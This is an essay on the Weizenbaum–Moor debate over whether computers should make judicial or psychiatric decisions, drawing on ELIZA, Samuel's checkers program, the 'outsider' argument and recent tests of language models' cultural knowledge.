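# Competence and the decisions computers should not make

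## The dispute and what it means for a computer to decide

Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether computers should make decisions about people's lives. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that some tasks, including judging and counselling, should not be given to computers, however intelligent they become. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, replied in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that a computer might one day make such decisions as well as people do or better, and that only evidence can settle whether it does. The only decision he would permanently keep from computers is what our basic values should be.

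Neither man thinks anyone has proved a limit on how intelligent a machine could become, and both worry about people who accept a computer's output because a computer produced it. They disagree about what would follow if the machine were good at the job.

### ELIZA and Weizenbaum's book

Weizenbaum came to the question through ELIZA, a program he wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s that let a person hold a typed conversation with a computer. Weizenbaum (1966) explained the mechanism in *ELIZA*, with the declared aim of dispelling its magic. The program scans a typed sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords; the largest dictionary he had tried held about fifty. The keywords are ranked. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranks "I", on the theory that people who talk about everybody usually have somebody in mind. The highest-ranked keyword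 in the sentence has a list of templates. One of them splits "It seems that you hate me" into four parts ("it seems that", "you", "hate", "me"), and a companion rule inserts the third part into a stock phrase to print "What makes you think I hate you". The rule works the same way whatever the third part is. If the program finds no keyword, it prints a remark with no content or returns to something the user typed earlier.

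The keywords and rules sit in a separate file called a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who lets the client do most of the talking. Weizenbaum picked that setting because a therapist can ask about something without seeming ignorant of it. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. The patient thus supplies the understanding that the program lacks. Weizenbaum already saw a danger in this. People were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and ELIZA showed how easily a machine creates an illusion of understanding, "hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility".

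The best-known reaction came from Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was. After typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), from the Eliza Archaeology project, sets out the two versions of the story that he published, in 1967 and 1976. He concluded that even short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Such stories are weak evidence for that conclusion. Her wish for privacy doesn't show that she thought the program was listening, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary.

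Some psychiatrists wanted computers to treat patients. The month after Weizenbaum's paper appeared, *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) proposed doing so. A passage from the proposal, reprinted by the mental-health organisation eMHIC, describes a possible system handling "several hundred patients an hour", which the human therapist would help design and run. Kenneth Colby, who had worked with Weizenbaum for a time, moved his program to Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, he argued that patients in state hospitals saw a therapist perhaps once a month if they were lucky, so an artificial therapist available at any hour would be an improvement, whatever its drawbacks. Colby was comparing the machine with the care patients actually got, and Moor later reasoned about computer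 decisions in much the same way.

Weizenbaum objected to computer psychotherapy even if it worked. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, his reply to a hostile review of his book by McCarthy, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, Weizenbaum (1976) points out that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. He feared that therapy by machine would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects, and that this view of human beings would do too much harm to the whole culture. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure people if it destroys essential parts of their personalities. He thought work on a computer psychotherapist premature, but asked whether it would be immoral to attempt one with the tests for efficacy and side-effects that are customary in medicine. McCarthy's rewording helps with the harm to patients,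 because a trial could look for damage to their self-image as a side-effect. But no trial would detect damage to a culture's image of humanity, and Weizenbaum gave no evidence for his belief that it would occur.

Weizenbaum's book extends the objection from the clinic to the courtroom. In a passage that Moor quotes at length, Weizenbaum calls it "a monstrous obscenity" to ask what a judge or a psychiatrist knows "that we cannot tell a computer". The question assumes that judging requires only information, which programmers could transfer to a computer, and he thought that even asking it was a sign of madness. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976), a Stanford computer scientist who built expert programs, reduced the book to a short argument: we do wrong when we cause people to be treated as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand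 human problems, because they must leave out whatever in human experience language cannot describe; therefore we do wrong to give them tasks that call for understanding and empathy. Buchanan doubted that the first premise was as simple as it looks, since we sometimes want to be treated as anonymous units, as when we vote.

Weizenbaum said his broader main point was that no single way of seeing the world, whether science, religion or the computer metaphor, is enough to understand it. He also denied setting any upper limit on machine reasoning. He argued that computers are outsiders, whose intelligence will always be alien to some human affairs because they learn from a different experience of the world. The limits he cared about were moral. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that the limits on using computers are "ultimately statable only in terms of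 oughts".

### The plan of Moor's reply

Moor first asks whether computers decide anything, then how competently they could do it (competence being the ability to perform at a given level), then what evidence would reveal their competence, and only then whether there are decisions they should not be allowed to make. This order helps his argument, because readers who reach the moral question have already agreed that a computer's skill at judging or counselling is an empirical question. Weizenbaum would object at the first step, since he thinks computers should not do these tasks however competent they turn out to be.

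Readers sometimes take Moor to be more permissive, or more reassuring, than he is. In *Philosophy of Computer Science*, which describes a university course that assigned Moor's paper, Rapaport (2005) summarizes Moor's view as being that there are no decisions computers shouldn't make as long as their record is better than ours, though it remains up to us to accept or reject what they decide. This summary leaves out Moor's exception for basic values and is hard to reconcile with his claim that in some circumstances we should give up the power to override a computer.

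Throughout the paper, Moor considers only electronic and mechanical devices that are not persons. He excludes the possibility that some computers are persons to keep civil rights out of the discussion. In a note he says that the machines he means may be very good at particular kinds of decision, but that no single one has enough variety of abilities, "among other things", to count as a person. That description easily fits the checkers programs and medical advisers of the 1970s, but it fits less well with a chatbot that will attempt almost any question. The exclusion of such a chatbot has to rest on the "other things", which Moor does not list.

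### Two senses of deciding

A sceptic might object to Moor that computers don't decide at all. To make this objection precise, Moor separates two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it is just selecting a course of action, as someone does when picking a card during a card trick. In the broad sense, it also includes investigating the possible courses of action and evaluating them, and the selection is based on that evaluation. The sceptic is then claiming that computers decide only in the narrow sense, as a flipped coin does. Weizenbaum came close to this view. He wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and then described computers as very sophisticated coin-flippers.

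If computers settled matters only the way a coin toss does, Moor's later questions would have no point, because nobody asks whether a coin is competent or how it weighed the alternatives.

His counterexample is a checkers (draughts) program that Arthur Samuel ran on an IBM 704 in the 1950s. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes the program in enough detail to follow a single move from start to finish.

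When its turn comes, the program lists every legal move, then the opponent's possible replies to each, then its own answers to those. It cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops early. Samuel estimated that there were about 10<sup>40</sup> choices, which would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries to consider at three per billionth of a second. In the opening, the program usually looks three moves ahead, counting each side's move separately, and it looks further when a capture is pending, up to a limit of twenty.

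It then scores the positions at the ends of these lines with a weighted sum, or polynomial:

score = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>

Each x measures how the two sides compare on one feature of the board, and each weight w sets how much that feature counts. The most important feature in the sum is the balance of pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men.

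The program works backwards from the scored positions, assuming that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the machine. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of +20 or −7, while another allows replies that lead to +4 or +3. The first move leads to +20 only if the opponent cooperates, and a good opponent would choose the reply that leads to −7. The program therefore plays the second move, which leads to at least +3.

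One copy of Samuel's program, Alpha, adjusts its weights during games against a second copy, Beta, whose weights stay fixed until Alpha has proved the better player. At each turn Alpha compares its score for the position one move earlier with the score it now gets by looking ahead from the current position. If the new score is higher, the old one was presumably too low, so the features that had counted in Alpha's favour should have had more weight and those that had counted against it less. If the new score is lower, the opposite correction applies. For each feature, Alpha keeps a running tally of how well the direction of its contribution has matched the direction of these errors. It resets the weights from the tallies, reversing a weight's sign if the match becomes negative. Alpha also changes which features it uses. Samuel supplied 38 besides the balance of pieces, with 16 active at any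 time and 22 in reserve. A feature that repeatedly ranks last goes to the back of the reserve queue.

The first trial ran to 28 games. Alpha played extremely badly at first and learned erratically, but by the end it was described as "a better-than-average player". Samuel reported that eight to ten hours of machine time was enough for the program to learn to play better than the person who wrote it. Moor adds that it beat a champion, but in a later progress report, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel still described the program as unable to outplay checkers masters. Whether the program makes decisions doesn't depend on its skill, though, since bad players make decisions too.

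The program fits the broad definition of deciding because it finds the available moves, evaluates where they lead, and selects one based on that evaluation. Moor calls this "a paradigm of decision making".

### Three ways of resisting the conclusion

A sceptic might reply that the computer only calculates, and that the people watching it add the talk of options and evaluations. Moor answers that "calculates" is also an interpretation. On one level a computer is only a physical system, and we have to read its states as symbols even to say that it adds two numbers. Anyone who accepts that interpretation needs a reason to reject the further one, that the computer decides. Programmers also speak of a machine deciding whether one string of characters matches another. Moor lets the sceptic dismiss this as jargon and relies instead on the checkers program, to which, he says, the language of decision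 applies naturally.

ELIZA casts doubt on that last step. Its users found it natural to credit the program with understanding, and they were mistaken, so a word isn't justified just because it comes naturally. It is better to argue from what each program does. Weizenbaum's own test of understanding was whether a subject can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, not whether it can keep a conversation going. ELIZA, which discards nearly everything the user types, fails this test. Deciding can be tested in a similar way. ELIZA selects a reply by rank and rule and never compares where different replies would lead, so at most it decides in the narrow sense. Samuel's program does compare where different moves would lead, and it plays a different move if the comparison comes out differently.

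A harder version of the objection replaces the computer with a clerk who works through Samuel's polynomial with pencil and paper, without knowing that the numbers relate to checkers. Few people would say that the clerk decides the move. Moor observes that a human player could also use the polynomial, though more slowly, and would still be making decisions, but that player, unlike the clerk, knows the game. Still, something evaluated the position. Samuel had never seen it, and after training he had not even chosen the weights. The most plausible candidate is the whole procedure, whoever or whatever carries it out. This answer will satisfy anyone who wants to know what controls the move. It won't satisfy someone who thinks that evaluating requires a mind that grasps what is at stake, but that person has changed the objection to one about consciousness.

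Moor answers the consciousness objection by arguing that people often make decisions without being conscious of them. We choose food and clothes without knowing why, so companies pay for research into influences that buyers don't notice. A driver in heavy traffic can make a series of complex decisions while thinking about something else, and won't notice them without reflecting on them later. Since our awareness of our decisions ranges from full to none, Moor infers that awareness is not an essential feature of deciding.

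The inference goes a little too far. His examples show that a particular decision need not be conscious, but not that something which is never conscious can decide, because every decider in them is a person who is awake, has purposes, and could think the matter over afterwards. A critic can still say that unconscious decisions count as decisions only because they belong to a conscious life. The examples do mean, though, that the critic has to explain what consciousness adds to investigating, evaluating and selecting, given that all three can apparently go on without it. Perhaps it matters a great deal to whether we may blame the decider, or whether the decider cares about the outcome, but it is hard to see what it adds to settling which move gets played or which prisoner gets parole.

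The remaining objection accepts that a computer can carry out the process but holds that the humans using it make the decisions. Moor thinks that this confuses the *ability* to make a decision with the *power* to make it. Having the power means being in the right situation and having the authority. Many people may have the ability to make the decisions of a United States president, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. The voters use the president to make decisions, but it does not follow that the president makes none. In the same way, people can delegate decisions to a computer, and it can still be the one that decides even though they are using it.

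The analogy answers the objection, but it is weak in one respect, because a president can be held responsible for a decision and a computer can't. Moor acknowledges later in the paper that computers that are not persons may cause outcomes but have no legal or moral responsibility for them, and that "one cannot sue a computer". The critic is therefore right that humans keep something, but what they keep is responsibility, and they can keep it while giving the decision to a computer.

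Moor had a practical reason for insisting on the word. Delegating a decision means delegating control, and people who regard the computer as only an instrument will underestimate how much control they have handed over. Weizenbaum agreed with Moor on this point, having made a related complaint in 1972. He argued, in a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), that when "no human is any longer responsible" for a machine's output, nobody has a basis for challenging it.

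Moor's definition fits one common arrangement poorly. He describes power as situation plus authority, but one can exist without the other. For example, an official may hold all the authority and sign whatever the computer recommends. The computer formally only advises, but its selection takes effect every time. Weizenbaum was describing such people in 1966 when he wrote of the "ultimately responsible" human who must keep judging how far to believe the output. If that person stops judging, the decisions have been delegated to the computer even though nobody chose to delegate them.

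### Calculation and judgment

Weizenbaum could accept everything so far and still object. His book is subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*, and he distinguished deciding from choosing. The encyclopedia article *Joseph Weizenbaum* explains that he saw deciding as a computational activity that can ultimately be programmed, and choice as the product of judgment. In these terms, Moor has proved that computers decide, which Weizenbaum never denied. His objection would be that they cannot choose.

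How well this holds up depends on what judgment means. One passage that Berry quotes from the book does not apply the word to computers because they would reach a decision by logic alone, through a process "which could have only one outcome". The checkers program is a counterexample to this version of the contrast. With its weights and search depth fixed, it always makes the same move in a given position, but the rules of checkers do not dictate that move, and when Samuel wrote, no known method guaranteed even a draw. The program estimates from incomplete evidence, using weights it got from earlier games, and much of what people call judgment fits that description. Having a single outcome is also not obviously a fault, since a master who sees the winning move at once would not play another either.

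The contrast between judgment and calculation also differs from the one between humans and machines. Weizenbaum took it partly from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had written that certain human policymakers "did not judge; they calculated". If people can calculate where they should have judged, keeping a human in the post does not guarantee judgment, and a defender of Weizenbaum has to explain what the human adds.

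A better reading puts judgment earlier, in settling what the task is and what counts as doing it well. The same encyclopedia article reports Weizenbaum as holding that this is a creative act which draws on human values, and that whoever installs a computer to make decisions has already made a choice that has consequences for the people affected by them. Samuel's paper supports this view in a way that Moor does not mention. The program treats having more pieces than the opponent as good because Samuel programmed it that way. Reversing the sign of that one term makes the program play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and it gets better at this with practice. Samuel wrote that the experimenter must fix this sign, and that it is in effect one of the instructions that define the machine's task, so the program had no part in setting the goal that guided its learning.

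Choosing an end does differ from working out how to reach it, but the difference is narrower than Weizenbaum needs, for two reasons. First, the program revised its subordinate standards, including which features mattered, how much, and even whether a given feature was good or bad. A computer can therefore set some criteria for itself, and only the final goal was beyond the program's reach. Second, Moor does not object to reserving the final goals for people, since that is close to his own ban on letting computers decide our basic values. To extend the argument to judges and psychiatrists, Weizenbaum would have to show that their daily work consists of choosing ends. Some of it seems to, as when a judge who must say whether a driver took reasonable care partly settles what "reasonable" will mean, but other tasks, such as working out the date on which a sentence ends, do not involve choosing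 ends.

Weizenbaum also wrote that we do not now have any way of making computers wise, and so we ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. Moor could accept this, because the word "now" makes the ban depend on what computers can currently do, and evidence can show whether that has changed. But in the same passage Weizenbaum says that a computer's decisions rest "always and necessarily" on bases that no human being should accept. Neither the lack of wise machines in 1976 nor the difference between calculating and choosing supports a claim that strong. He bases it on the view that a computer, whatever it can work out, remains an outsider to human life.

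## The argument that computers are outsiders to human affairs

Weizenbaum bases his claim that computers should not judge or counsel people on a comparison with foreigners. He argues in his book that every culture has large areas of life in which nobody from another culture can decide responsibly. A foreigner can always produce some answer, if only by flipping a coin, but the basis for it "must be inappropriate to the context", in words that Moor quotes. Weizenbaum thought that computers are outsiders in this way to all human beings, since they do not share the life, culture or experience of the people whom a decision concerns.

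*The Limits of Computation* recounts that Weizenbaum was born in Berlin to a Jewish family, fled Nazi Germany with his parents at thirteen and settled in Detroit. A child who emigrates becomes an insider by living among the people of the new country, but Weizenbaum believed that no computer could do the same.

### The argument step by step

Weizenbaum spread the argument over several pages of the book and summarized part of it in his reply to McCarthy's review. Set out in order, with one unstated step supplied (step 5), it runs as follows:

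1. People come to understand human affairs through socialization, which means learning from their experience of living in the world as human beings.
2. A computer's socialization must differ from a human being's.
3. So a computer's intelligence, however great, will always be alien to some human concerns.
4. Judging and psychiatric treatment are among those concerns.
5. When a decision maker's intelligence is alien to a matter, its decisions on that matter rest on bases that no human being should accept.
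6. So computers ought not to make judicial or psychiatric decisions, even if some of the decisions turn out to be "correct".

The argument does not limit how intelligent a computer could become, so building a more intelligent one would not refute it. Weizenbaum reminded McCarthy that he had warned against calling a task impossible for computers merely because nobody yet knows how to program it. The argument also applies to other nonhuman organisms, so a highly intelligent dolphin would be as unfit to be a judge as a highly intelligent computer. Today in Science History quotes Weizenbaum as saying that "no other organism, and certainly no computer" can confront human problems in human terms.

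Weizenbaum was less consistent about how much of human life is alien to computers. He wrote to McCarthy that a computer's intelligence must be alien "with respect to a certain range of human affairs", but in the passage that Moor quotes he wrote "any and all authentic human concerns". The broader claim is hard to believe, since staying alive is an authentic human concern and a computer can help with it by working out the dose of a drug. The narrower claim is more plausible, but Weizenbaum would then need to show that judging and psychiatry fall within the range, which he treats as obvious.

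Weizenbaum also gave little direct argument that a computer's socialization must differ from ours in a way that matters. The *Preface* to a later book on humans and machines quotes him asking what the difference is and replying that the answer is so obvious that the question is ludicrous, and adds that he did not bother to give it. His own book does offer an illustration, describing how he and his wife used to stand over their sleeping children and speak to each other in silence. Each knew what the other was feeling because each was feeling it too, and it is hard to think of anything one could type into a computer that would replace that shared feeling.

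The geneticist Joshua Lederberg thought this part of the book deserved to survive. In *Weizenbaum book* (1976), the text of a review he had sent to the *New York Times*, he complained that most of the arguments about what machines would never do were repeated statements of personal faith. But he found one "more persuasive kernel", the claim that the knowledge of the world underlying compassion and judgment requires a lifetime of having been human, or "in a word, of having shared love". Lederberg added a condition that Weizenbaum did not, that the people we trust for ethical leadership must qualify on the same grounds. If shared experience is what fits someone to judge, then a human judge who grew up rich and has never feared eviction may still be poorly fitted to judge a tenant.

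Lederberg's condition shows a problem with inferring "unacceptable" from "alien" (steps 3 to 5). Human beings are alien to one another in varying degrees, and we accept decisions from people who only partly understand us. Buchanan noted that Weizenbaum's view, taken to its extreme, would rank the worst human decision makers above the best programs anyone could ever write. To avoid this, Weizenbaum needs to explain why the gap between a computer and a person differs in kind from the gap between a bad judge and a defendant.

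### Moor's reply: information and competence

Moor answers that the argument "confuses lack of information with lack of competence". A foreigner who tries to settle a family quarrel in a strange country will probably do it badly, because the foreigner lacks information, such as who in the family speaks for whom or which remark was an insult. Moor sees no reason in principle why an outsider who has the information a decision requires could not decide competently. He grants that there may be good reasons to deny outsiders the power to make certain decisions, but such reasons would not show that outsiders lack competence.

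This claim is modest, but in one way it doesn't need to be stronger. Weizenbaum said that a computer's bases for decisions are "always and necessarily" unacceptable, and a single coherent case of a competent computer judge would defeat "necessarily". Moor does not have to show that such a computer exists or is likely to.

He gives two examples. A physician from outside a tribe may make better medical decisions than anyone in it, and a computer that has never had a bacterial infection may be very competent at making decisions about infections.

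The physician example works because the villagers and the physician all want the fever to end, and everyone can see when the treatment has worked. It works less well when the physician has to know what the patient's family would count as a good result. *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with social workers about computerized decision tools, contains such a case. One participant said that people in the Bangladeshi community often regard handing a relative's care to others as a failure of the family, and that a social worker in adult care will take that into account. An outsider who didn't know this might offer paid carers, thinking it an obvious kindness.

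Moor could also use this case to support his view, because the social worker conveyed the point in a sentence. A reader who has never met a Bangladeshi family now knows something that would change the decision. But because the sentence says "often", the reader can't tell whether this family feels that way. The reader also doesn't learn how to raise the subject without shaming anyone. Much seems to depend on such details. One social worker said in the interviews that the hardest decisions were the small everyday ones, because staff make the big ones with managers, health services or police. People tend to write down the considerations behind big decisions, which helps outsiders learn about them, but they write far less about how to word an awkward question at a family's kitchen table.

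The infection example is true, but it is an easy case. Having had pneumonia doesn't help anyone choose an antibiotic, so it doesn't matter that the computer lacks that experience. The example refutes the claim that computers are alien to *all* human concerns, but Weizenbaum can give up that claim and keep the narrower one.

A better test would involve experience that does seem to bear on the task. Most psychiatrists have never heard voices, yet they treat people who do, and most judges in custody disputes have never lost custody of a child. Both are outsiders to what they deal with, but many become good at their work through training and listening. These cases support Moor better than his own examples do, but they don't settle the matter. A psychiatrist who has never heard voices has still been frightened and confused and can draw on that experience, whereas a computer, on Weizenbaum's view,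 has no such experience to draw on.

### What "bases" means

Moor also objects that Weizenbaum never explains what he means by the "bases" of a computer's decisions. The word could mean the internal process that produces a decision or the reasons the computer could give for it.

On the first meaning, a difference between computers and people proves little. Moor points out that whether a computer decides on the same basis as a human depends on how we describe the activity. Samuel's checkers program looks a few moves ahead, as a human player does, but it scores positions with a polynomial. If a computer ever became better than people at some kind of decision, Moor expects that its internal process would differ from theirs, so the difference is hardly a defect in itself.

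On the other meaning, the claim that the bases must be unacceptable looks false. A precedent that settles a case settles it no matter who cites it. Moor thinks it conceivable that a computer could justify its decisions with detailed legal precedents, or even with a superb theory of justice, and Weizenbaum offers no argument that it could not. (How much such stated reasons reveal about competence is a separate matter.)

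The comparison with foreigners suggests a meaning that Moor leaves out. The trouble lies in the background of experience that a foreign judge brings to a case, which determines what the judge notices and what seems important. The judge has the same kind of brain as a local one and may give fluent reasons, so neither the process nor the reasons need look odd. *Judging Computation* gives a similar reading of Weizenbaum, in which part of his unease concerned the use of computers that do not understand the problem they are deciding.

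This reading makes better sense of what he wrote, but it doesn't justify "always and necessarily". If the wrong background leads a judge to overlook things that matter, other people should eventually be able to find the oversights in the judge's decisions or reasons. Suppose that over many years and many kinds of case, an outsider's decisions and reasons are as good as an insider's. Somebody might still object to being judged by an outsider, but the objection would be about who is entitled to judge rather than whether the outsider understands.

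### McCarthy's counterexample and Kuipers's revision

McCarthy disputed an earlier step in the argument, the claim that different experience produces an alien intelligence. In his answer to Weizenbaum's reply, he wrote that people who are both deaf and blind overcome their handicaps and "develop world-views surprisingly similar" to everyone else's. He proposed a public debate on questions including whether it is impossible for a computer to understand humans. He also protested that Weizenbaum seemed to think the alienness of computers so well proved that all work towards a computer psychiatrist was obscene.

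The best-known case supports McCarthy up to a point. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, learned language from words that her teacher spelled into her hand, and wrote books that sighted readers had no trouble following. Later research on blindness provides better evidence than a single life. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found nearly the reverse of the old philosophical idea that people born blind could memorize facts about colour but never understand it. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but they reasoned about colour in the same way. Both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. The blind participants had never seen a colour, so they must have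 built this understanding largely from what other people said.

McCarthy's example of a deaf and blind person supports Moor's view that information can make up for missing experience, but it doesn't show that this is true for computers. Such a person still gets hungry, feels pain, and has been held by a parent, and Weizenbaum could say that this is the experience that counts. The example shows that a mind can lose two major senses without becoming alien. One would have to examine a mind that had no body or childhood to know what effect their absence has.

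Weizenbaum had himself once described understanding as a matter of degree, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967). He observed that a reader "brings something of himself" to a text, so what the reader understands depends on the reader as well as on the words. He concluded that neither people nor machines ever understand absolutely, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. If that is right, every judge also lacks full human understanding, though to a lesser extent than a computer, so the argument has to show that a computer understands too little for the purpose.

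Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, turned this into an argument about competence. After attending a short seminar with Weizenbaum, he wrote up the good points that he thought Weizenbaum's book made poorly. Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"*, accepts that an "enormous cultural gulf" would separate people from any intelligent computer. He writes that social scientists can say a great deal about how much common culture a professional, such as a psychiatrist or a judge, needs to share with a client. He argues that a computer would share too little, so using one in these roles would be inappropriate "as a technical judgment, rather than as a moral judgment".

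Kuipers's version is easier to defend than the original and commits its defender to less. A technical judgment can vary from job to job, so it might rule out a computer as a marriage counsellor but allow one to decide appeals against parking fines. It can also change if the gulf narrows, and nothing in Kuipers's note shows that the gulf can't narrow. Moor would have little to object to, since Kuipers has replaced a moral prohibition with a testable prediction about competence. Weizenbaum would probably have objected strongly. He thought that using even a successful computer psychiatrist would be wrong, partly because it would lead patients to see themselves as objects, and Kuipers's version gives no grounds for that view.

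### Whether information is all that an outsider lacks

Moor's reply assumes that outsiders lack only information, and that they can in principle acquire it. The British philosopher Peter Winch had already given a reason to doubt this. In *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964), he discussed the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard's account of the Azande, a people of central Africa. When the Azande wanted to know whether somebody had bewitched them, they gave poison to a fowl and asked an oracle to kill it for one answer and spare it for the other. They then checked the result on another fowl, with the meanings of death and survival reversed.

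Evans-Pritchard was about as well informed as an outsider can be. While he lived among the Azande, he ran his household by consulting the oracle, and he found this as satisfactory as any other method he knew. But he thought he had found a contradiction in their beliefs. The Azande held that witchcraft is inherited and that examining a dead body can reveal it. A few positive results should therefore prove that a whole clan are witches, and a few negative ones that none of them are. The Azande did not draw these conclusions. Evans-Pritchard thought they had failed to follow their ideas through because they took no theoretical interest in the subject. Winch replied that the European who insists on following the ideas through is the one making the mistake, because the Azande were not using them as a scientific theory.

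If Winch is right, someone can know every fact about a practice and still misjudge what counts as a mistake within it. That would be a serious failing in a judge, who might know all the facts of a case and still wrongly treat a customary promise as a badly drafted contract.

Moor's answer is that Winch explained the point of the practice to his readers in an essay, and the explanation is information too. Winch thought that outsiders could come to understand another society by extending their own ideas of what makes life intelligible. He thought they had somewhere to begin, because birth, sexual relations and death shape life in every human society. This last point helps Weizenbaum more than anything he wrote himself. An English anthropologist and a Zande farmer both have parents and both expect to die. A computer has only people's descriptions of these things, so it lacks the starting point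 that Winch thought made understanding between cultures possible. But McCarthy's example of people born blind also applies here, because they know about colour only from what others have told them, and they reason about it well.

Another reason for doubt is that experts cannot put everything they know into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can recognize a friend's face, for example, without being able to list what makes it recognizable. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people do not recognize patterns by searching through lists of traits, and that having a body lets them do things that no robot programmed with rules of thumb could do.

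Moor concedes a good deal to Dreyfus in the same paper. He agrees that people usually take in a situation as a whole, and can do so even when it is ambiguous. His example is the sentence "Christopher Columbus had global recognition which no computer has ever had". Readers see several meanings at once and know which of them are puns, without being aware of analysing anything. But Moor denies that such abilities must be impossible to program. What seems capricious at one level may follow laws at another, and a computer may be able to carry out the processes that we are unaware of.

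That reply shows only that a computer could have tacit knowledge, not how it would get it. In 1979 this was a large gap, because programmers mostly had to write down the rules that an expert program used, and they could not write down rules that nobody could state. Programs that learn from examples have since closed part of the gap. English speakers cannot state most of the rules they follow in ordering adjectives, but language models have learned to follow them from sentences that people wrote. So knowledge that people cannot state may still leave traces in their writing, and a computer can learn from those traces. Knowledge that leaves no trace in writing is a harder case, and what passed between Weizenbaum and his wife over the sleeping children may be partly of that kind.

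Aristotle's account of practical wisdom raises a further difficulty. Practical wisdom is the ability to see what to do in a particular situation, including when a good rule doesn't fit it. Aristotle noticed that young people can excel at geometry but do not seem to have practical wisdom. His explanation was that practical wisdom concerns particular situations, which become familiar only through experience. A young mathematician could memorize a book of ethics and still handle a quarrel badly. On this account, judges improve by deciding cases, seeing the results and correcting themselves, not only by acquiring information in advance.

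A computer can process more cases than any judge, and its designers can let it learn how they turned out. It is less clear whether a competent decision maker must also regret its mistakes. A judge who has sent an innocent person to prison may become more careful for life. A computer might make the same correction by adjusting some numbers, without regret. If it then decides as well as the judge, regret was useful to the judge but is not necessary for competence. Reasoning alone cannot settle whether the adjustment would work as well as regret does, particularly in cases unlike any that came before.

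### What distance is good for

Outsiders lack experience that information may not make up for, but their distance from a dispute can also help them judge it. Courts exclude judges who are related to one of the parties for this reason. Adam Smith built a moral theory around the same idea in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), where he argued that we judge our own conduct fairly only when we view it from the position of an impartial spectator, who has nothing to gain or lose.

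In Adam Smith's most famous illustration, a European hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China, makes some melancholy remarks, and goes back to his business. He would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day, but he sleeps soundly after the deaths of millions of people he has never seen. Smith asks what keeps people from acting on such lopsided feelings, and answers that they can adopt the view of an impartial spectator. The example also shows what distance can do to somebody who doesn't adopt that view, since the man cares more about his finger than about the Chinese because they are strangers to him.

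Some medieval Italian cities hired their chief magistrate, the *podestà*, from another city to keep local factions from capturing the courts. He served a short term, often a year or less, and afterwards had to answer for his conduct. This practice counts against the idea that only insiders can judge responsibly, because the cities chose him for being an outsider. But he was only partly an outsider. He had no family ties to the local factions, but he usually shared the citizens' religion and much of their law.

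The *podestà* shows that Weizenbaum and Smith are discussing different kinds of distance. Smith's spectator has no part in the dispute but is familiar with the kind of life it arises from. The spectator sympathizes with the people involved by imagining being in their place, and would be no use without that ability. A computer has no relatives and cannot be injured, so it can meet the condition of having no personal stake more easily than any human judge, though it might still inherit a bias from the material it learned from. Weizenbaum flatly denied that a computer can put itself in somebody's place or do something that serves equally well.

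### Whether language models are informed outsiders

When Weizenbaum condemned even asking what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, people still had to put that knowledge into the computer themselves. Language models now learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including court judgments, quarrels and letters from the bereaved, which describes far more lives than a judge could live or hear about. Roger Schank, an AI researcher, made the case for a computer of this kind before one existed. In *Can Computers Decide?* (2001), he pointed out that each person has had only a few particular experiences, while a computer can draw on everything that any number of people tell it.

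ELIZA could not pass Weizenbaum's test of drawing valid conclusions from what one is told. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* explains that this was because it kept no representation of the person typing. Current models plainly do better, but it is not yet known how well they do when the people concerned live differently from most of those who wrote the training text.

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests one part of this argument with 1,696 questions about everyday life in 45 parts of the world, including Bangladesh, Peru and Zimbabwe. People wrote the questions, on subjects such as food and greetings, and five others checked each one. In the harder version, a model must mark each of four possible answers true or false and scores only if all four are right, so guessing would succeed about 6% of the time. People scored about 92%, while the best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o,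 scored 61.5%. The models did worst on questions about North Africa, South America and the Middle East.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models very probably know more. The kind of mistake the models made is more informative than the score. They had particular trouble with questions that have several right answers, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use. They tended to settle on one answer, as a tourist might who has read about chopsticks but not spoons. More information would fix this, so the result fits Moor's diagnosis better than Weizenbaum's. But the test covers only knowledge that fits into a quiz, and a model could get full marks and still not know how to talk to a family about care for a grandmother.

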